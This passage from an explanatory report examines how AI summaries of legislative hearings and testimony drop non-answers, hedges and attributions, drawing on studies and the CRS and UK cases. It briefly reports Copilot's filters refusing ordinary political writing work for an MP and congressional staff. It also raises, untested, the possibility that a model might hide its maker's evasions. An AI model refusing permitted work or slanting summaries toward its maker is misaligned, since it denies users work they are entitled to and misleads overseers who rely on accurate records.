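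In a further test, Kwon let three of the models check the note against a reliable directory, and they made no wrong grants. The equivalent for a hearing would be to give the second tool the transcript as well as the summary.

### Quotations and links to the transcript

Lawyers already cite depositions by page and line. Court reporters typically number 25 lines on each page, according to *BLT* (2023), a test of whether language models can handle simple tasks with legal text. The prototype by Farzi and colleagues uses these numbers, so clicking a citation opens the cited passage. A model also rates whether the passage supports the whole sentence. In one example, the prototype marks a citation as insufficient because the summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the cited testimony gives only the amount and doesn't mention life insurance. The researchers have not reported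 a test with users.

Quotations make AI answers faster to check. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had 31 crowdworkers evaluate AI answers to 480 questions, in styles ranging from direct quotation to free rewriting. Compared with direct quotations, the workers needed over 40% longer to check a sentence when a model had only reworded the quotations, and up to three times as long for the freest answers. But they rated the quoted answers as less fluent and less useful. For a hearing, a sensible compromise is to quote the few words whose meaning is in doubt and paraphrase the rest.

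Links can help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, showed 20 people medical notes beside AI summaries. With links, moving the cursor over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. On questions about summaries that contained errors, the share of correct answers rose from 12.5% without links to 70% with them, and the average time fell from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. Readers without links were about as confident in their answers as readers with them, though most of those without links answered incorrectly.

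Experts judged 129 of the 159 links fully correct, while 18 slightly changed the meaning and 12 were wrong. A link also can't point to something the summary left out, but readers could press a key to highlight every passage of the note that had a counterpart in the summary. In a hearing transcript, the same feature would leave an omitted question unhighlighted.

### Whether anyone checks

Most people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults throughout March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in only about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

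People seem to check few references even when asked directly to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over 22%, and they used the other chatbots' references even less. Their satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

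Committee staff have much more reason to check than someone searching Google, and they may have to defend the summary to a member. But staff in a hurry may treat a page number as proof that someone has checked the passage.

Labels for certainty can also confuse readers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about labels showing how confident a chatbot was in its answer. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it meant the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources had small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. If a hearing summary were marked "Certainty: low", readers might also think the model was unsure of its summary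 when the witness was unsure of the facts. Quoting the witness's "I believe" avoids this confusion because it shows who was unsure.

Thorough human checking is slow. In the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check a typical summary of about 150 words and its links against a note of about 300 words. People also miss errors. Fox and colleagues cite a software vendor's study in which clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. The vendor had an interest in that result, but the result is still a reason not to treat a person's signature as proof that a summary is correct.

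The most useful human check of a hearing record is probably to read every exchange marked "not answered", "unclear" or "disputed", plus a sample of those marked "answered" to catch evasions that were wrongly marked as answers. At 240 words a minute, someone could read 50 exchanges of average length in under half an hour, but would need longer to judge the difficult ones.

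## AI summaries in use between institutions and their overseers

Legislatures, government departments and commercial publishers already use language models to process legislative material. Few have published an evaluation, and none of those evaluations appears to have measured how the models handle non-answers. The most widely reported result concerns bills rather than testimony.

### The Congressional Research Service trial

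The Congressional Research Service (CRS) summarises bills for Congress and has a backlog. On June 25, 2026, its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Less than 3% of the summaries met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026). Legis1, a political news and data service, puts the number of summaries at 3,000. The two figures are consistent if each bill went to three models on average, which would mean fewer than 90 summaries passed.

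Public accounts of the trial don't name the models. The newsletter First Branch Forecast, in *Pulling Threads*, dates the test to 2024, so the models were probably much weaker than current ones. The newsletter also reports that Nick Wagner of Learning Journey AI ran his own test after the hearing and found very high accuracy at very low cost.

These results may not conflict. Wagner tested later, and accuracy is only one of the four CRS standards. A summary that an analyst would have to rewrite before publication might be accurate by his test but still fail at CRS. The 3% figure is the share of summaries CRS thought were good enough, and it doesn't mean that the other 97% contained false statements.

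The figure can't be applied to hearings either, because bills and testimony are difficult in different ways, and a model could summarise one well and the other badly. Many bills consist of instructions to strike words from an existing law and insert others, so their effect is clear only to someone who has that law at hand. A bill has no witness, however, so a summariser doesn't have to notice evasions or judge how sure a speaker was. Testimony is usually easier to follow sentence by sentence, but its meaning depends on who is speaking and what a member has just asked.

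CRS now wants to use AI for smaller steps, such as identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. In fiscal year 2027 it plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. If it publishes its criteria and some of the failed summaries this time, other legislatures could learn much more from the tests.

### How congressional staff use chatbots

In June 2026, a summary of an amendment from Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office entered the public record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said that most staff use AI. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, an August 2026 Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer, opens with the incident and draws on internal policies and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. The House and Senate both allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini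 for official work, and the House also allows Claude.

One Republican aide said that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the members' questions. The reporters' investigation gives no examples of AI summarizing testimony, so it doesn't show how common that is. But an aide who wants good questions from a chatbot will probably give it earlier testimony, or an account of it. If that account leaves out an unanswered question, the chatbot is unlikely to suggest asking it again.

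House guidance prohibits staff from entering constituents' information into a chatbot, making deepfakes, or using AI to decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. The rules, as reporters describe them, don't mention hearing summaries. Nobody the reporters asked knew of either chamber disciplining a staff member for breaking the rules, and most staff said they didn't know what the rules were. Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin's staff may use AI to speed up their work but not to generate final products such as speeches, and the office makes unannounced checks.

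Checking can also take more time than the chatbot saved. Stan (2026) reports in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that, according to lawyers who prepare legislation for Congress, fixing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than drafting one. A lawyer sees the text of a bill before it becomes law, but an internal summary of a hearing may go straight to a member without such review.

### Tools built by parliaments and departments

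The House of Lords has a prototype AI tool that summarises the written evidence committees receive. Davies, Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, writes in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (2026) that the tool has shown potential but still needs testing with committees.

Davies also noticed that the groups involved in an AI project often value the same output differently and give different accounts of how the project went. She therefore drafted an evaluation plan that covers what problem the team wants to solve, whether the problem needs AI at all, and where people are likely to disagree. The plan is sensible, but it leaves accuracy to separate technical assessments. For a summariser, the people doing those assessments would have to decide whether leaving out a non-answer counts as an error.

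Another of the UK projects could affect hearing summaries more than the summariser itself. Officials planned to trial AI transcription of select committee sessions in autumn 2026, with what Davies calls "light-touch intelligent editing". If that editing removed an "I think" that mattered, every summary made from the transcript would lack it too, and readers could find the omission only by checking the recording.

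Copilot has caused a different problem because its filters block or deflect requests that look like political advocacy. They stopped one MP from using it to write a newsletter, and Copilot has also refused to criticise politicians for staff in Congress. A filter like this might interfere with a summary of a hostile exchange, although neither account describes such a case. If a summary left out the hostility, the omission would not be obvious to the user, as an outright refusal would be.

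Canadian federal departments have tested an AI tool, ParlBrief, to help summarise meetings of the committees that oversee them (Hemmadi, 2025, *Federal departments test AI tool to help monitor what Parliament is doing*). Staff must send senior officials a summary within three hours of a meeting's end. ParlBrief transcribes the recording with OpenAI's Whisper, summarises it with Cohere's Command R+ and assesses its tone with a Mistral model. An official then writes the final report from these documents, and a manager reviews it. The tool would save an hour per report and 520 hours a year, according to an estimate in an internal memo.

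In 2025, four departments tried ParlBrief on old meetings and compared its summaries with those staff had written, which is a good way to find omissions. The results don't appear to be public. Omissions would matter to the departments as well as the committees. If a minister promises figures and the summary leaves out the promise, the officials who should supply them may not know anyone is waiting. Measuring tone wouldn't help much with non-answers, because a witness can avoid a question politely.

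Only one of these projects has published scores, and it is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2024, Amazon Web Services tested Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, for Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. It was prompted for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page numbers.

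Five ASIC employees scored these summaries and human ones without knowing that AI had written any of them. The human summaries got 61 of 75 points (81%) and the model's got 35 (47%), as Information Age reported in *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors found that the model missed key points, included incorrect information and highlighted strange things. But the team had spent only a week improving the model and its prompts, and three of the five assessors later said they had suspected an AI trial. The submissions were also written documents, in which nobody was answering questions.

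### Machine-written accounts that anyone can read

Some websites publish AI accounts of hearings within days, long before most official transcripts appear in print. Citizen Portal, an American site, places a notice above each article stating that AI wrote it and that "AI makes mistakes". The notice refers readers to the video of the full meeting, but the site's own copy requires a paid membership.

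In the UK, Beyond The Vote places a summary above the transcript of a committee session, which makes errors in the summary much easier to find. Its page for a *Justice Committee* session (2026) shows that a language model writes these summaries, since the placeholder text is that "no LLM analysis has been generated" yet.

Beyond The Vote's *Procedure Committee* (2026) covers a session in which MPs gave evidence about written questions to ministers. The chair welcomed six MPs as witnesses, but the summary describes the session as evidence from three and gives only their views. The page lists all six by name above the summary, so a careful reader could notice the gap, but would have to read the transcript to find out what the other three said.

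The summary also has a list headed "Key findings". One of these is that the Table Office, whose clerks check MPs' questions before sending them to ministers, applies its rules "inconsistently and with excessive strictness". This was a complaint by witnesses, not a finding of the committee, and the clerks were not there to answer it. The summary attributes the complaint correctly elsewhere on the page. The error seems to come largely from the heading, since a model asked to list findings will list some even if the source has none.

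Another of the summary's "findings" was that all three witnesses avoid AI because writing questions by hand is quicker. Only Ben Obese-Jecty gave that reason. Charlie Dewhirst called himself "a bit of a luddite" and said he doubted that AI would help him pursue a line of questioning.

A summary's intended readers also affect what it includes. GovSpend's summaries of public meetings concentrate on budgets, vendor evaluations and upcoming contracts because its customers sell to governments, according to the company's *Searching in Meeting Intelligence*. That focus is reasonable for those customers, but a journalist or an auditor reading the same summary might need the exchanges it leaves out.

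### One hearing, several accounts

Citizen Portal published at least four articles about the June 25 hearing on CRS. The Committee on House Administration has posted three of the exchanges word for word, so readers can compare some of the articles with what people said. This comparison is an illustration and can't show how often errors occur.

Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026) covers an exchange with Representative Stephanie Bice. She asked whether CRS might build its own language model for bill summaries or whether that would cost too much. Donfried described a tool to help analysts with their workflow. Bice tried again, suggesting that CRS was therefore not looking at building a model. Donfried returned to the workflow tool and added that "if the Library gets funding", CRS could train a model on legislative data and would then be in a position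 to produce summaries. (CRS is part of the Library of Congress.)

The article quotes Bice's first question in full and reports that CRS would concentrate on its workflow for now. It also keeps the condition about funding, which is the most important qualification in the reply. But in its version CRS would train a model only if the Library "provides funding". Donfried was telling Congress that the Library needed money, and the article makes the Library the source of it. The article also omits Bice's second question, which was the best sign that the first reply had not settled the matter. A more faithful version might be:

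> Donfried was asked twice whether CRS would build its own model. She described a workflow tool and said that funding for the Library would put CRS in a position to train a model. She did not say whether the cost would be prohibitive.

Another exchange was summarized better. Representative Laurel Lee asked what AI uses CRS had found that could help offices answer constituents quickly. Donfried advised members to "go to CRS first" and said she was not confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. Citizen Portal's *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI* (2026) places the question next to the reply and quotes "not confident" exactly. It doesn't say that Donfried named no such use, but a careful reader can infer this. Some would read her reply as an implicit "none that I'd recommend", so quoting it was probably the right choice.

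The biggest attribution error is in Citizen Portal's *Mr. Griffith presses witnesses on AI political bias* (2026). It mentions a "Dr. Don Fritz" who had urged caution and, separately, an unnamed witness who agreed that scepticism was needed. Donfried was the only witness. The transcription software probably transcribed her name wrongly, and the model then presented her as two people.

The fourth article, Citizen Portal's *Chair urges CRS to balance bold AI innovation with impartial, trusted analysis* (2026), covers the opening statement by the committee's chairman, Bryan Steil, who praised an AI tool built by one member's office. According to the article, he also noted that such tools "raise questions for CRS and committee oversight". The committee's prepared text, *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, contains no such reservation. He may have added it when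 speaking, so the difference is a reason to check the video but does not prove that the article invented the remark.

| Point | Committee's material | Citizen Portal's articles |
|---|---|---|
| Type of meeting | Full committee | "Subcommittee" in one article |
| Condition for training a model | The Library "gets funding" | The Library "provides funding" |
| Bice's second question | Included | Omitted |
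| Donfried's doubt about AI analysis | "Not confident" | "Not confident", in quotation marks |
| Identity of the witness | Karen Donfried | "He" in one article, split into two people in another |
| Chairman's reservation about office-built tools | Absent from the prepared text | Present |
| Share of AI summaries that met CRS standards | Not given | Not given |

None of the four articles reports the under-3% result, which FedScoop treated as the main news. The committee's selection of exchanges, headed "top takeaways", also omits it. That selection features three Republicans, whose party ran the committee. People also choose what to leave out, and they may have political reasons.

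Another summary, Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), changed "less than 3%" to "about 3%" and gave the wrong date for the hearing in its text. The page doesn't identify its author, so a person may have made these errors. First Branch Forecast, which has human writers, also dropped "less than" and wrote "3%".

All four Citizen Portal articles mention that the hearing, or the part they cover, ended without a formal vote. Only the article on funding mentions that the witness had not committed to something, namely changes to a public data service. The site's software can therefore report that something did not happen. It probably checks for votes because its designers built it for councils and other bodies that vote. Adding an instruction to check for unanswered questions might be just as easy.

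Citizen Portal has recorded non-answers in other hearings. *Lawmakers press OSTP on federal procurement rules and model evaluation* (2025) covers testimony by the head of the White House science office. According to the article, he told a senator he was "not familiar" with how much data centres would raise household electricity bills, and gave no timetable for new purchasing rules. A committee aide would need to know about both non-answers. The article dates the hearing to September 17, five days after the article was published, but the official record of what appears to be the same hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), gives September 10.

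### What a lost non-answer does to oversight

A recent exchange of letters in the UK shows why recording a refusal can matter. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its published report contained redactions. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions.

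On December 4, 2026, White (2026) replied for Anthropic that "we are not able to provide the Committee with the unredacted report" (*METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She explained that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a letter under the same title. He pointed out that this was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

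Byrne could write that letter because he knew that Anthropic had refused and why. Suppose that his staff had given him this summary instead:

> Anthropic explained that the redactions protect commercially sensitive information and said that it broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

White's letter supports all of this, but the refusal is missing, and it was the reason to write again. There may be even less time to follow up in a hearing, because the witness leaves and the committee moves on to another subject.

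A summary that turns the refusal into a position causes a different harm. White wrote that withholding the information makes METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. A model could easily condense that to "Anthropic is considering whether to share the redacted material with the committee." That credits the company with a willingness the letter doesn't express. The committee might then wait for a decision nobody promised, and later accuse Anthropic of going back on its word.

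A briefing for the next session based on the first summary would omit the subject, while one based on the second would list it as something the company was working on. Nobody who read only the briefing could tell that there had been a refusal. Further rewriting can also add certainty, as happened in the repeated-paraphrase experiments. The committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it will "track recommendations and commitments" and revisit unanswered questions. If it relied on faulty summaries to do this, it would miss some real questions and track some commitments that nobody had made.

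### Why exact words matter

A summary can broaden a denial by leaving out the period it covers. Narayan (2026), the UK's minister for AI, wrote to the same committee on September 23 that he "did not send a letter to my Cabinet colleagues on AI regulation last week". A summary might report that the minister denied writing to colleagues about AI regulation. But his denial covers only one week, and the letter doesn't make clear whether he was counting back from its own date or from that of the letter he was answering, September 16. He may never have written such a letter, but a committee that wanted to know would have to ask again, and it would see this only if the summary kept "last week".

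Perjury can also depend on a witness's exact words. The US Supreme Court overturned Samuel Bronston's perjury conviction because his reply about a company's Swiss account was literally true. Hedges also affect whether a statement is a lie. If nobody tested a system, a witness who says "I believe we tested the system" is wrong, but is lying only if they don't believe it. A summary that drops "I believe" can make a mistaken witness look dishonest.

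A witness who refuses to answer a question relevant to a congressional inquiry can be held in contempt of Congress. In *Quinn v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that a witness who objects to a question can't be convicted of refusing to answer unless the committee has made clear that it still demands an answer. The record therefore has to show the question, the objection and the demand. A summary that reads only "the witness declined to answer" leaves out the question and the demand, and one that reads "the witness discussed the company's safety policy" leaves out the objection as well.

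Prosecutors would use the official transcript, not a chatbot's summary. Relying on a summary is a risk earlier, when staff decide whether a lawyer should review the transcript.

Witnesses also need an exact record if they want to correct it. An Australian Senate committee's list of *Additional Documents* includes a witness's clarification, received on October 17, 2025, of evidence she had given on September 30. A reader who relied on a summary from the week of the hearing would have missed the correction. If the summary had also obscured what she originally said, the reader might not have seen what needed correcting.

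In May 2024, ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the AI summary from the agency's trial "wasn't misleading, but it was bland". A senator asked for the report on the trial. Amazon's draft, released later, stated that some of the summaries had contained misleading information. The chair may have been speaking of the summaries as a whole, but readers can compare the two statements only if they have an exact record of what he said. If a summary of the hearing had reported only that he found the AI's work bland, it would have left out his claim that the work wasn't misleading, and readers would have had no reason to notice the difference.

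### Witnesses who expect a machine to summarise them

Witnesses and their lawyers already think about which sentence will end up on the news. If they expect committee staff to read AI summaries, they can prepare for those too. An adviser could cheaply put several draft answers through a popular chatbot to see which one produces the most favourable summary, and nobody outside the company would know.

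In the experiments, models recognised open refusals much more reliably than dodges, so such an adviser might learn that a confident reply on a related subject is less likely than "I can't answer that" to appear in a summary as a non-answer. Several models also represented early speakers best, which would favour putting the main message in the opening statement. If so, witnesses would benefit from covert evasion, which is the hardest kind for a committee to detect, and be penalised for refusing openly. There is no evidence yet that witnesses are adapting their testimony in this way.

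Members can also adapt by pointing out when a witness has not answered. If a member says, "You have not told us whether you tested it before release," the transcript records the non-answer in words that a model can copy, which would help human readers too. But a member could say this unfairly after a good answer, so the summary should attribute the remark to the member.

### When the witness's company made the model

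Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave evidence to the UK committee on October 13, 2026, according to its page for *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether safety testing before release should be compulsory and whether companies would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents. A company could have good reasons to avoid answering these questions with a plain yes or no.

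Staff might summarise such a session with a model made by a witness's employer. In Congress, the approved chatbots come from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The UK Parliament is testing Microsoft's Copilot, which has long relied on OpenAI's models, and aims to have 1,000 active users by April 2027. Relying on a witness's employer for the summary creates a possible conflict of interest, whether or not the summary is biased, and a committee could reasonably want to avoid it.

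One sign of bias would be a model reporting evasions by its maker's competitors but leaving out similar evasions by its maker. No one appears to have tested hearing summaries for this. The Washington Post investigation notes that lawmakers are responsible for regulating the companies whose chatbots they use, but it doesn't report a case of a chatbot favouring its maker. At the June hearing, Representative Morgan Griffith complained that chatbots give left-leaning answers to political questions, but this is about a different kind of bias and a different task.

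A committee could take simple precautions without waiting for proof, such as using a model from a company that is not testifying or comparing summaries from two competing companies' models. Matching summaries could still be wrong, because models often make the same mistakes and the companies may share an interest in how the public sees their industry.

### The case for using AI

Without an AI summary, there is often no summary. Few people have time to read a three-hour transcript, and the official version can arrive very late. The printed record of the September 2025 Senate hearing carries a typesetting date of February 2026. In Canada, 46 standing committees typically meet twice a week, and staff who have to report on them within three hours often work overtime. An aide, a journalist or a member of the public can learn even from a flawed summary that a hearing dealt with something they care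 about.

The newspaper group Hearst, which owns the *San Francisco Chronicle*, uses AI in this limited way. Its software checks government sites every hour, transcribes new meetings and alerts reporters to keywords, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *San Francisco Chronicle Excellence in AI Innovation*. Reporters can also ask a model for a summary, which they follow up by making calls and checking the facts themselves. An error in the summary may waste a reporter's time, but it is unlikely to reach readers. The local-meeting test, in which chatbots did well on short summaries and badly on long ones, supports this approach.

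Human accounts deserve the same scrutiny. ASIC's employees gave the human summaries 81% of the available points. After the UK session in October, but before the transcript was available, the committee's press release quoted Byrne's description of "disarray among the tech giants" over safety rules. That description may be fair, but it is one questioner's framing and doesn't identify which companies disagreed with each other.

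AI might also help committees get answers from witnesses. In *AI could finally make congressional hearings work better* (reposted by QOSHE), Stuart Brotman, a senior fellow at the Media Institute, proposes that staff use a model to read depositions, financial disclosures and earlier testimony, and to find where a witness's likely testimony would contradict their past statements. The model could then draft a series of questions in which each answer leaves the witness less room to evade the next. Brotman argues that if staff know how a witness is likely to dodge, they can write the follow-up before the hearing.

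Brotman bases his optimism mainly on a conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Claude, not on a test, and he acknowledges that members could use AI-written questions for partisan purposes or stop thinking for themselves. But preparing questions is a safer use than summarising, because a member or an aide can read a suggested question before anyone asks it, and a bad one does little harm if they reject it.

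The same approach could help committees track unanswered questions over several years, a tedious job that people often don't do. Obese-Jecty told the Procedure Committee that the Foreign Office sometimes answers a written question by referring to an earlier reply, which refers to another. After following three or four of these references, he finds that the department never answered the original question. Software could follow such a chain in seconds. It could also list every promise to "get back to you", record the date and check whether a reply had arrived.

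Such a list would depend on the software detecting non-answers, and the tests on presidential interviews suggest that it would miss many. Committees could still benefit, because they often have no complete list. Even a list of half the unanswered questions would give members more to pursue than they have now, provided that nobody took a question's absence from it as proof that the witness had answered. If each entry linked to the transcript, a member could decide in a minute whether to ask again.
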